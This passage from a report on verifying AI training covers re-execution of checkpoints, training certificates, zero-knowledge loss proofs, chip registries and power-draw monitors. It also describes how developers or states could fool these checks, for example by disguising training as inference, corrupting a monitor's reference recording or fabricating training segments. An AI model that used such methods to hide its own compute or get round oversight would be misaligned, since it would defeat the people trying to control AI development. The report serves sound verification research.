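| False segments in a run of 10,000 | Repeats for a 90% chance of catching one | Repeats for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 4 | 5 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 1% | about 230 | about 300 |
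| A single segment | 9,000 | 9,500 |

Random checks therefore work much better for some rules than for others. A developer that wanted to hide a large part of a run's compute would have to falsify many segments, and rerunning a few dozen segments chosen at random would probably expose it. A ban on a particular kind of data is harder to enforce, because a small dataset may fit into one segment, which random checks could miss.

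The formula assumes that the Verifier recognises every false segment it repeats. If it recognised only half of them, the 22 repeats would give a 68 per cent chance of detection instead of 90 per cent. The Prover must also hand over fingerprints of all its checkpoints before it learns which segments the Verifier will draw.

*SciCheck* (November 2026) compared this formula with experiments on three kinds of small network, each with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. The Verifier repeated ten segments of 50 steps from each run. When the trainer had fabricated 10 per cent of the run, 31 to 49 per cent of runs passed, depending on the network, while the formula predicts at most 35 per cent. When the trainer had fabricated 30 per cent, 2 to 4 per cent passed, and at 50 per cent none did. The highest pass rate, 22 out of 45, was mostly due to the random draw happening to miss the fabricated segments. In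 one of those 22 runs, however, the Verifier repeated a partly fabricated segment and the error was within its tolerance. If the trainer had tampered with only one segment, the ten repeats would have found it 1.5 to 12 per cent of the time.

*SciCheck* also tested a method that needs no checkpoints. The Verifier trains its own model and compares statistics about the gradients, such as their average size and spread, with those the trainer submitted. This exposed some kinds of tampering but barely detected fabricated runs. Given one fabricated and one honest run, the best detector rated the fabricated one as more suspicious at most 56 per cent of the time, when random guessing would give 50 per cent. With the comparison included, the whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing time as retraining the model, even though the ten repeats took less than a second and a half. Scientists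 who share small experiments might accept that, but no regulator could supply that much computing time for a leading model.

### Rounding errors and outsourced training

The Verifier's tolerance determines how much a cheat can hide in a repeated segment. In the image-recognition networks that *SciCheck* tested, some chip operations gave slightly different results each time, and the tolerance had to be as high as 0.84 for some runs. At that level, the reported weights can differ from the repeated ones by up to 84 per cent of the distance the weights moved during the segment.

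*OVIG* (June 2026) deals with this problem for customers who pay an outside provider to fine-tune a model. It compares gradients instead of weights, because the rules for updating weights can shrink an unusual gradient until it is hard to notice. Before the provider starts, somebody runs honest training on several kinds of chip and records how much the gradients differ, from the smallest differences to the largest. The limits are three times these differences. After the training, a committee repeats a random sample of intervals and rejects any interval where the differences exceed the limits at any point in the range.

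The tests covered two language models, an image classifier and an image generator, with limits calibrated on ten types of chip. Before the threefold margin, the check rejected at most 0.43 per cent of honest steps. With the margin, it rejected at most 1.1 per cent, a rate that occurred when the limits came from training on a different dataset. The check caught all the standard departures from the agreed procedure in the intervals that the committee opened, including using only nine-tenths of each batch and using less precise arithmetic than the provider had declared.

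*OVIG* also reports attempts to change a model's answers with alterations small enough to pass the checks. None succeeded against *OVIG*'s own limits. Against a distance test like the one in Proof-of-Learning, attempts succeeded more often when there was more training between checkpoints. On the language model Qwen3-4B, none succeeded with a checkpoint at every step, 31 per cent did with one every 400 steps, and all did with one every 2,000. A version of the memorisation test let 86 per cent through. The comparison is a little unfair to Choi and colleagues, because they meant the test to work alongside re-execution, but the result is a good reason not to use the test alone.

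*OVIG* estimates that a committee of five checking 5 per cent of the intervals in a million-step run would increase the computation required by 14.3 per cent. The example is small because the provider trains only 25 million of the model's 4 billion weights.

The scheme also relies on a deposit from the provider, who loses some or all of it if an interval fails. In the same example, a deposit of about $493 makes cheating unprofitable when the committee checks 5 per cent of the intervals, and about $2,436 when it checks 1 per cent. *OVIG* assumes that the provider cares only about its expected profit, that most of the committee is honest, and that the provider can show the committee its training data. These assumptions are fair for a cloud company with a paying customer, but a government that wants a military capability might accept almost any financial loss and would not show its data to a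 rival's committee.

### Certificates written during training

In all the methods so far, the Verifier repeats segments after the run, so it needs the checkpoints, the data and suitable chips. *Training Witnesses* (September 2026) moves the repeats into the run. A separate program on the trainer's machines records fingerprints of every batch, of the weights before and after each step, and of the other values the training software carries from one step to the next. It then picks about 1 per cent of the steps at random and repeats them immediately. The trainer can't tell which steps the program will pick until their results are on record. The output is a signed certificate that anyone can later check on an ordinary processor.

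Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the program uses a fixed formula to combine them into a much shorter list of numbers and hashes that list. A cheat would have to alter a great many weights at once to leave the list unchanged, which makes the change easier to detect when the program repeats a step. The hash after each step must also match the hash before the next step, so training done between the two would cause a mismatch.

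The tests used models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. When training was split across two chips, the program increased running time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. It almost always detected data that had been added, removed or substituted in amounts that earlier research on data poisoning suggests are large enough to do harm. The memorisation method of Choi and colleagues could not reliably detect added data in the same tests.

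A trainer who controls the machine might interfere with the program that writes the certificate. The formal proofs in *Training Witnesses* assume a cryptographic method of showing that the program ran unaltered. The fast version, which produced the running times above, relies instead on obfuscation, and assumes that the trainer cannot extract the program's secret keys, imitate it, or change it without invalidating the certificate. This is probably secure enough for a public leaderboard of research models, like the one the program's developers have built. But a state could have specialists study the program for months on its own machines, and the certificate could then be trusted only if the obfuscation withstood their efforts.

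The scheme also allows one attempt per certificate and treats an abandoned run as a failure. This stops a trainer from retrying until it escapes the checks by chance. But the OPT team restarted its run by hand at least 35 times for honest reasons, so a version for large models would need a way to certify restarts.

### Proving that data was absent

To prove that a book was in the training data, a Prover only needs to identify one batch that contained it and show that the run used that batch. Proving that the book was absent requires showing that none of the recorded batches contained it and that the run used no others.

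*Training Witnesses* can answer both kinds of question because its certificate covers every step. The certificate stores fingerprints of all the short passages in each batch. To check for a text, someone calculates the fingerprints of its passages and looks for them in the certificate. If they are missing and the chain has no breaks, the run did not use those passages. This works even when the developer publishes only the final weights and the certificate. A developer could therefore show, without revealing its training data, that the data did not include the questions from a public test.

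Such a proof has two important gaps. First, the search finds only exact wording, not paraphrases or translations. Second, the book may have reached the model indirectly, if the run started from weights that another developer had trained on the book, or used synthetic text from a model trained on it. To rule this out, the Verifier would also need certificates for each of those earlier models.

Re-execution gives weaker evidence that nothing undeclared was used. If the declared data leads to the reported checkpoint, the provider could have used little else in that segment. The check can be very sensitive. In its tests on language models, *OVIG* detected inputs in which the provider had changed a single token. But the check covers only the intervals that the committee opens. If the committee opens 5 per cent of them, a single altered interval has a 95 per cent chance of going unchecked.

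### Testing a finished model

Authors and journalists usually have no transcript or certificate, only access to the finished model. A membership test uses the model alone to estimate whether a given text was in its training data. The usual sign is a surprisingly low loss, meaning that the model predicts the text better than expected for text it wasn't trained on.

A low loss can also occur because the text is formulaic or because other websites have quoted it at length. A normal loss is even less informative, because the model may have trained on the text early in the run and since forgotten most of it. Choi and colleagues saw memorisation fade in this way after its peak. According to *Training Witnesses*, statistical tests of this kind can usually show only that data was present.

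False alarms can outnumber correct flags when most of the tested texts were not in the training data. Suppose a test flags half of the texts that a model trained on and 5 per cent of those it didn't. A publisher runs it on 10,000 articles, of which 100 were in the training data. The test flags 50 of those 100 and 495 of the other 9,900, so only about 9 per cent of the 545 flagged articles were in the training data.

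The publisher would do better to compare whole groups of articles. If thousands of its articles have lower losses on average than similar articles that the model can't have seen, chance is an unlikely explanation. A fair comparison group is hard to find, though. Articles published after training ended are certain to be new to the model, but they also cover new events, which could by itself raise their losses. The developer can more easily provide a fair group. Under the method of Choi and colleagues, the Prover leaves the last texts in the prescribed random order out of training, so they resemble the training data in every other way.

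Membership tests also need the model's loss, and the developer of a closed model may be the only one who can calculate it. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, show how an auditor could trust the developer's figure. They use a zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates that the result of a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers that went into it:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as the loss on a text, and what results it would accept.
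2. The developer sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, which ties it to that version of the model.
3. The auditor chooses the texts.
4. The developer runs the model on them and sends back the result with a proof.
5. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the weights.

The developer fixes the weights before it sees the texts, so it cannot train the model to do well on them. A method like this could strengthen OpenAI's record of pre-training loss, which outsiders currently have to take on trust. If OpenAI still has the weights of the 13 models, an auditor could choose new text and get proof of each model's loss on it.

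Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof for 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. They added up the times measured for the main operations on artificial inputs, so a complete proof for a real model may take longer.

The proof shows the auditor how well a particular set of weights predicts certain texts, but not what data or how much compute produced those weights. Liang and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee of a model's provenance or safety. In a membership test, it establishes the loss but not the reason for it. It also does not show that customers are using the same weights. That would require a separate proof for the model's answers, and Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, put the time needed to prove a single pass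 through a model with 13 billion weights at close to 15 minutes.

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle cover the training as well, letting a Prover demonstrate its whole training history without revealing its data. Xia and colleagues report times for a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the model. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one step takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving BLOOM's three and a half months of training would take almost 300 years on the same number of chips, or about three years if proving became a hundred times faster.

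## Monitoring compute from outside the developer's records

A developer that trains a second model in secret still needs chips. Chips are easier to track than data or code because nobody can copy one and each has its own serial number. A leading training run needs so many chips, and so much power and cooling, that most buyers are data-centre operators. Few factories can make sufficiently advanced chips. In 2023 Shavit put the number worldwide at under two dozen.

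The hardware alone doesn't show what it is computing, so most proposals for monitoring chips rely on the developer's records to explain what the chips were doing, then check that explanation against data from the chips.

### Shavit's design

Shavit's 2023 proposal works in five steps:

1. An international body keeps a registry of every training chip and its owner.
2. At random moments, on average once every ten days, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip and copies the model weights in its memory. The developer stores this snapshot. The chip keeps a hash of it in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts.
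3. The developer keeps a training transcript for every run and gives the Verifier hashes of the transcripts that account for the snapshots.
4. The Verifier draws chips at random from the registry. For each one, an inspector confirms the serial number, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering. This can happen in the data centre or, if the developer doesn't want inspectors there, at a neutral site.
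5. The two sides test whether the transcript really leads to the snapshot, for example by re-execution on computers that both trust. If it does, the Verifier checks whether the run obeyed the rules.

In a large run, each chip holds only a fragment of the model, but that fragment contains millions or billions of numbers that a different run is extremely unlikely to produce. A developer that hid a run would have a snapshot with no transcript, or with a transcript that doesn't lead to it.

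Without the transcripts, the snapshots would be useless. An inspector can't tell from a fragment of weights what data produced it, or even how large the model was, so the developer has to keep transcripts of small runs as well as large ones. This would be a considerable burden, but it would let the Verifier discover runs missing from the developer's files.

The chip could also store a hash of the planned data and settings when a run begins. The developer doesn't yet know when the snapshots will happen or what the weights will be, so it can't invent a plan to fit them. This method doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, and neither does the seed that Choi and colleagues calculate from the data.

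The design has several weaknesses. It relies on inspectors to notice when an owner has tampered with a chip. Some states might also suspect the chipmaker, which writes the firmware, of helping the Prover. And because firmware can't reliably distinguish training from other heavy computing, some chips would have to be exempt. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the Prover lets the Verifier monitor.

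### How many chips to inspect

The Verifier only needs to inspect enough chips to find at least one from each large run. Shavit's formula for the number is

s = [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − (H ÷ (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × M)))] × (M ÷ T)

Here, s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period of M days, and p is the chance of detection the Verifier wants. H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the FLOP one chip can do in a day, T is the length of the run in days, C is the number of chips the Prover owns, and f is the number of snapshots per chip per day.

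Suppose a developer owns 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and uses some of them for a forbidden run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The Verifier wants a 90 per cent chance of catching the run within 30 days.

- At 10^15 operations per second, one chip does 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so the run takes about 114,600 chip-days.
- To finish in 30 days, the developer needs about 3,820 chips, or 3.8 per cent of its stock.
- At 0.1 snapshots a day, the chance that a chip saved at least one in 30 days is 1 − e^(−3), or 95 per cent.
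- A chip drawn at random therefore has a 3.6 per cent chance of holding evidence of the run.

s = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0363) ≈ 62

Sampling 62 chips every 30 days comes to about 758 a year. Shavit's table gives 771, assuming the developer spreads the run over a whole year and needs only 314 chips. The figures are close because a slower run uses fewer chips but gives the Verifier more chances to sample one of them.

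| Size of run (FLOP) | Inspections a year if the Prover owns 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.56 × 10^24 (Google's PaLM) | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | Too few chips for the run | 60 | 6,020 |

Larger runs take fewer inspections to find. For a run the size of Grok 4's, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the Verifier would need to inspect only about 1,500 chips a year out of 10 million. The formula overestimates the number of inspections needed, because it assumes that the run uses every chip at full speed. At a more realistic 35 per cent of full speed, the run in the example would occupy about 10,900 chips, and the Verifier would need 21 inspections per period instead of 62.

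A snapshot from before the run crossed the legal limit doesn't prove a violation, since the developer might have stopped there. The 90 per cent figure therefore applies only to runs that reach at least twice the limit, unless the Verifier halves H in the formula and accepts about twice as many inspections. The number of inspections needed for a model of any given ability also rises over time, because chips get faster and training takes less compute as methods improve.

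Shavit estimated the staff needed for a worldwide system that would look for training runs of about 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The system would require roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, it would need 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 or so that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

### The chip registry

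All these figures assume that the Verifier samples chips from a complete list of those the Prover owns. To build that list, Shavit would have monitors count chips at the factory and track them through cutting and packaging to the final owner. If a batch went missing, the last holder would be responsible. Owners would report sales and broken chips. The random inspections would also test the list, because an owner that had secretly resold a chip couldn't produce it.

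Chips sold before the registry began are harder to monitor. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find them all. Many more have been sold since. Baker and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia shipped half a million H100s in 2023 and 1.5 to 2 million in 2024. Missing even one in twenty of these would leave enough chips unmonitored for a very large training run.

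*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* likewise argues that the value of chip monitoring depends on how much of the world's chip stock it covers. It considers an agreement under which states would try to locate every cluster of more than trivial size. Inspectors could then look for hints of hidden clusters in the monitored ones. A state might do forbidden research on a small secret cluster but still need a large declared one to use the results, so inspectors could review declared training for new methods with no known origin. *How to Catch a GPU* treats moving chips into monitored facilities as preparation for most other kinds of enforcement.

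### Location checks before Congress

The United States may soon require something like a partial registry, though mainly to stop smuggling to China. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" within a year of the bill becoming law. The requirement would apply to the advanced chips the bill covers when companies export them or move them within a foreign country.

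The department could choose among facility inspections, company attestations, and signals from the chip itself, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A company attestation would be another self-report. Signals from the chip are the strictest option. Typically a server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds places the chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away.

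The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. Newsroom America reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

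Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections. These don't have to be random or unannounced, so an owner could prepare for them. Shavit's formula works only if the Prover can't predict which chips the Verifier will draw.

Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported in November that three chip measures might go into the annual defence bill. Congress was still considering legislation on 3 December, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Even if the Chip Security Act passes, it will show where exported chips are but not what they compute. It also won't cover chips that stay in the United States, where many leading developers do much of their training.

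### Devices on the chip and beside it

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three use hardware, and the others rely on staff and intelligence services. In its full form, each layer should be able to verify compliance on its own, so a state that defeated one would still face the rest.

| Hardware layer | What it records | Main advantage | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
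| Security features in the chip | Traces of the code, models and data that the chip used | Potentially the smallest margin of error | Basic versions are common; versions secure against a hostile state don't exist yet |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, between servers, or in and out of the building | Engineers can add some versions to existing chips | The strongest version needs new hardware next to the chips |
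| Analogue sensors | Power use, temperature, electromagnetic signals | Engineers can add them to existing chips, and the readings needn't pass through the owner's software | Researchers have tested power sensors on single chips; methods for interpreting the readings are incomplete |

Chip features would give the most detail, but the Verifier would have to trust a complicated product that the Prover's own suppliers may have made. Insecure chips might also need replacing. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices avoid this expense and can be much simpler. For precise results, though, inspectors might need one for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. One sensor per rack of servers would be far cheaper but less precise.

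A monitoring device inside a rival's data centre could also be used to spy. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple, public design. The Prover would scan the devices for additions and limit what they can transmit. The Verifier would seal them in cases that show tampering, and routinely inspect a random sample.

They expect that a determined state could get around all three hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. Measurements from outside the chip will probably always have a margin of error, so such measurements suit rules under which a small amount of undeclared computing does little harm. As training becomes more efficient, a developer can do more within the same margin.

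*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives the most detailed recent design for network taps. A device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world would hash all the traffic and send the hashes to the Verifier. Optical splitters, which divide light without electronics, would let the Prover see everything the Verifier receives, so neither side would have to trust the other's processors. The Verifier could later pick any hash and demand the data behind it, and a secure facility would check whether the declared work produces that data. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

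The taps would not stop undeclared training inside the building, but they would make it hard to send the resulting model out over the cables. Guards would have to watch for other ways of getting it out. The Prover would also have to store all its traffic for as long as the agreement required, so this method too depends on the Prover's records. The design is meant to work for data centres with 100,000 chips or more. Nobody has built the device, and the paper estimates that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration version.

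### Recognising training from power use

Most of the recent experiments measure power use. Modern chips already report their power use, temperature and clock speed. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a program to recognise training from these readings. Its average accuracy was 98.2 per cent across twenty ways of disguising training that it had not been trained on, but it detected only 42.6 per cent of training under the hardest one. A more basic problem is that software under the operator's control supplies the readings, so the operator could falsify them.

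Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a meter that the Verifier could own, a current probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 open-weight language models, did 24 other kinds of computing, or was idle. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work. It was right 97 per cent of the time on models that were not in its training data.

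Training can be recognised from a chip's power use because each step ends with an update to the weights, which doesn't happen in inference. During the update, the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory, so its power use dips in a characteristic way. Most of the useful signal was below 20 kilohertz, and the classifier worked nearly as well with a small fraction of the original 10 million readings a second, so a cheaper meter might be enough.

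Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99 per cent of cases for three of the disguises and 48 to 88 per cent for the hardest. Adding a rule for detecting the dip raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so an operator using them would need more chips or more time.

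The evidence for monitoring a whole data centre comes from simulation. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models a meter on the main supply. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause together to exchange results, so power use rises and falls about once a second. The rhythm drifts as individual chips slow down or heat up, so a test for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it. The paper instead uses a tracking method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a slowly changing frequency.

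When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It needs only a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each five-minute period, an honest data centre would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the evidence from a whole day into a single test with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent. They tried eight kinds of disguise, and seven hid little from the tracker. The strongest version of the eighth hid up to 73 per cent of the five-minute periods, though the day-long test still caught 87 per cent of those runs. Nearly all the remaining runs would have escaped that test no matter how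 long it continued. In a small experiment, this disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to train a model to the same standard.

The rhythm shows only that a data centre is doing something periodic. Some kinds of inference have a similar rhythm, and so does a control circuit on the A100 chip that Kimpson and colleagues measured. If an agreement allowed small training runs, the Verifier would also have to work out which run a rhythm came from and how big that run was.

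### Comparing a meter with the declaration

A Verifier that knows what a chip is supposed to be doing can look for any departure from it without needing examples of every possible violation. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200. He recorded the chip's current during its declared work, which was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle, and fitted a statistical model to these recordings alone. The resulting monitor flagged any five-second window that differed too much from them.

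The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. Kimpson also hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, within ordinary inference. The monitor detected all of them, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time and the test included less than half an hour of inference. With so little data, the true rate during inference could be as high as six false alarms an hour.

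The method depends on the quality of the reference. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle, which inspectors would notice immediately. Other faults raised no alarm, so Kimpson cautions that a lack of alarms is not evidence that the monitor works. With one incomplete reference, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work. It could fail in the same way if the operator had corrupted the reference with undeclared training.

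The reference recording is made on the Prover's equipment, so the Verifier again has to ask whether it was accurate and complete when it was made. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and spread it over several days, because with a reference from a single session the monitor flagged 29 per cent of ordinary text generation on other days. They should also occasionally run some known training to check that the monitor flags it. In the case where the monitor missed all 188 episodes, it flagged only 0.17 per cent of known training, so one such test would have exposed the fault. The test wouldn't catch every fault, because with some corrupted references the monitor still recognised open training but missed hidden training.

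An alarm means the chip did something undeclared, but not necessarily training. The monitor reacted just as strongly to scientific computing. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspection, which leads to questions and may have an innocent explanation.

Power readings are much weaker evidence of how much computing a chip did. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, studied this on A100 chips. The energy that a meter records is a sum:

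energy = (declared operations × energy per declared operation) + (hidden operations × energy per hidden operation) + overhead

Even if the Verifier knows that the declared operations took place, it doesn't know how much energy each one used. For the number format that Kimpson and colleagues treated as declared, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the values the chip was multiplying. An honestly declared run whose operations use more energy can therefore produce the same reading as a run that combines lower-energy operations with hidden work.

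In the worst case calculated, the hidden work could equal 1.16 times the most work the chip could have done in the declared format over the whole period. The figure can exceed 1 because other formats are faster. This is an upper limit that a real chip may not be able to reach. In a test, the hidden work equaled 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

The limit falls to 0.34 if the Verifier can re-execute the declared work and measure the energy it takes, and to 0.059 with further assumptions about the kind of hidden work and the chip's overhead. Re-execution helps only if the Verifier also knows the chip's clock speed during the original run; otherwise the limit stays at about 1. No trustworthy way to observe that speed is ready for use. A detailed and testable record of the declared work therefore makes a meter much more informative, but only when the Verifier also knows the clock speed.

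### From one chip to a data centre

Every physical measurement in these studies comes from individual chips. Gargiulo and Kulp used models with up to 21 billion weights, while Kimpson's had 168 million, about a thousandth as many as BLOOM. A leading training run divides one model among tens of thousands of chips, and nobody has tested these monitors on a run like that.

If 100,000 chips each had a monitor that gave one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine the readings of many chips or set a much stricter threshold, which might cause them to miss some hidden training. The reference would also have to include every declared activity. Kimpson's chip had three, but a company that serves many models to millions of customers might have hundreds.

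A data centre may be easier to monitor than a single chip because its power use seems to vary more during training. On the A100 that Kimpson and colleagues measured, power use varied by only about 0.4 per cent with the rhythm of training, because the chip had no others to wait for. Their data-centre model assumes a drop of around 30 per cent during each pause, based on published measurements of large systems. But they could not check the simulation against a real facility, since operators keep such data private, and their model of inference is untested. They plan to measure training on many chips with an external meter, but don't yet have the hardware.

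## Records and compute monitoring compared

A developer's records can describe a training run in detail, but only if the developer documented the run and shared the records. Compute monitoring can show that chips were running at times the developer has not accounted for, but it shows almost nothing about the data or the purpose of the work.

| | Developer's records | Compute monitoring |
|---|---|---|
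| Was there an undeclared run? | Rarely, unless the files contain a slip | Yes, if the run was large and used monitored chips |
| How much compute did a run use? | Precise, if the figures are true | Chip-hours precisely, operations only roughly |
| What data went in? | Yes, and re-execution can test samples of the answer | No |
| What post-training took place? | Yes, but the records are hard to test for reinforcement learning | At best, that some training took place |
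| What did the developer know of the risks? | Often, from risk reports, notebooks and messages | No |
| Cost | Low to keep, higher to check | Hundreds of inspectors; billions of dollars if chips need replacing |
| Confidentiality | Poor, because full records contain weights, data and methods | Good for chip counts and power readings, weaker for network taps and memory snapshots |
| Readiness today | The files exist; researchers have tried the best checks only on small models | Inspectors could start counting chips now; sensors and secure chips need more research |
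| Against a careless firm | Strong | Strong for large runs |
| Against a dishonest firm | Moderate; better where outsiders hold matching records | Fairly strong if someone else runs the meters |
| Against a hostile state | Weak | Potentially strong, but not yet |

A verifier can ask for a log two years after a training run, if the log still exists, but can meter a chip only during the run. If a regulator doesn't ask for power readings until after an accident, it will have to rely on bills and job logs instead.

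Records are also cheap to keep. Baker and colleagues calculate that storing the text a large model processes adds about 0.01 per cent to the cost of processing it. At the storage price they use, $90 for two terabytes, saving BLOOM's weights every 1,000 steps would have cost about $1,500. Leading models are bigger, and a checkpoint from which training can resume takes several times more space than the weights alone. Even so, a laboratory that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a run can't plausibly cite storage costs as its reason for deleting every checkpoint.

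Lists of chips are less sensitive than records of what the chips did, because those records include the weights and algorithms a rival would want. An enemy could use a list of data centres to choose military targets, but Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Some rules need only one kind of evidence. To enforce a cap on how many chips a state may own, inspectors have to find the chips but don't need to know what they compute. To enforce a rule that a developer must carry out a certain test, the Verifier needs only a record it can confirm. A ban on some kind of training requires both records and compute monitoring, because the Verifier has to account for everything the chips did.

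The three kinds of opponent differ mainly in how many other people's records they control. A careless firm leaves the forbidden run in its job log. A dishonest firm can edit its log, but it can't alter its cloud supplier's bills or change what former staff remember. A hostile state may also control the supplier, and it can intimidate the staff.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting compares the available chip time with the chip time that declared work accounts for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the aim as showing that too few chip-hours remain to violate an agreement.

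Training the declared model, with its 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, needed 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 4.4 million chip-hours if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, as the developer says they did. Suppose the data centre's meters show 7.5 million chip-hours.

7.5 million − 4.4 million = 3.1 million unexplained chip-hours

3.1 × 10^6 × 3,600 × (4 × 10^14) ≈ 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP

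If the developer used all of that to train the same model further, the total is 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, and the developer should have notified the Commission. If it trained a separate model, neither model reaches the threshold.

The gap may also have an innocent explanation. The chips may have served customers, or the team may have lost weeks to failed runs. The declared run may also have been slower than the developer said, since at 23 per cent of peak speed it would have needed all 7.5 million chip-hours. This last explanation is quite likely. Denain and Wu assume a range of 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training, at which a run of this size takes between 5 and 11.7 million chip-hours, so 7.5 million would be unremarkable if the developer had not claimed 40 per cent.

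| Possible use of the 3.1 million chip-hours | Records to request | Test or measurement |
|---|---|---|
| More training of the declared model | Later checkpoints; job logs after the declared end | Compare the released weights with the last declared checkpoint |
| Training of another model | Job logs, data purchases, project and staff lists | Power readings from the hours in question; staff interviews |
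| Inference | Customer bills and logs of requests | Repeat a random sample of requests |
| Failed runs | Abandoned checkpoints, error messages, notebook entries | Repeat a segment of an abandoned run |
| None: the declared run was slow | Time taken by each training step | Run the same code briefly on the same type of chip |

The Verifier should start with the last row because it takes little effort to check. The training log should show about 950 tokens per second per chip if the run reached 40 per cent of peak and about 560 if it reached 23 per cent, and a short test will show whether 560 is believable for that code. If the run was fast, the developer has to produce evidence of what else the chips did. If they were running inference on the same model at 10 per cent of peak, 3.1 million chip-hours would yield about 8 trillion tokens, and there should be plenty of evidence that someone received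 them.

A truthful declaration to the EU won't close the gap by itself. The European Commission (2025) tells providers in its guidelines to count the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic data they later discarded. They may leave out evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of a larger model whose outputs taught this one. Those activities also use chips, so a Verifier doing compute accounting needs a fuller list than the law requires. Providers may also report an estimate they believe to be within 30 per cent. A true total of 10^25 FLOP could therefore be reported as 7.7 × 10^24, but this margin is too small to explain the difference between the reported 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.08 × 10^25.

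Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this calculation. In one, the Verifier counts chip-hours and assumes that the developer ran its declared work efficiently, as in the example. This catches a developer that pads its declared hours, but it also flags honest developers with slow code. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier could help these developers speed up their code, perhaps for a fee, since more efficient code would lower their costs.

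The Verifier can also estimate the number of operations from power readings, but must allow for software that calculates some results twice to save memory. If the 70-billion-weight run did this throughout, the chips performed about 8.4 × 10^24 operations for 6.3 × 10^24 of useful training. At the same hardware speed, the extra operations would explain almost half of the missing hours. The bigger problem is that the energy used per operation varies so much. Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings alone could leave room for hidden work larger than the chip's whole declared capacity. They also had to assume that the declared work really ran. A power meter cannot confirm this, so the Verifier has to test the records, for example by re-execution.

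The remaining method is to check hour by hour whether the chips' power use matches the pattern expected from the declared work. The Verifier needs a trustworthy recording of that pattern. Kimpson showed that a corrupted recording can make a monitor miss hidden training without any sign of a fault.

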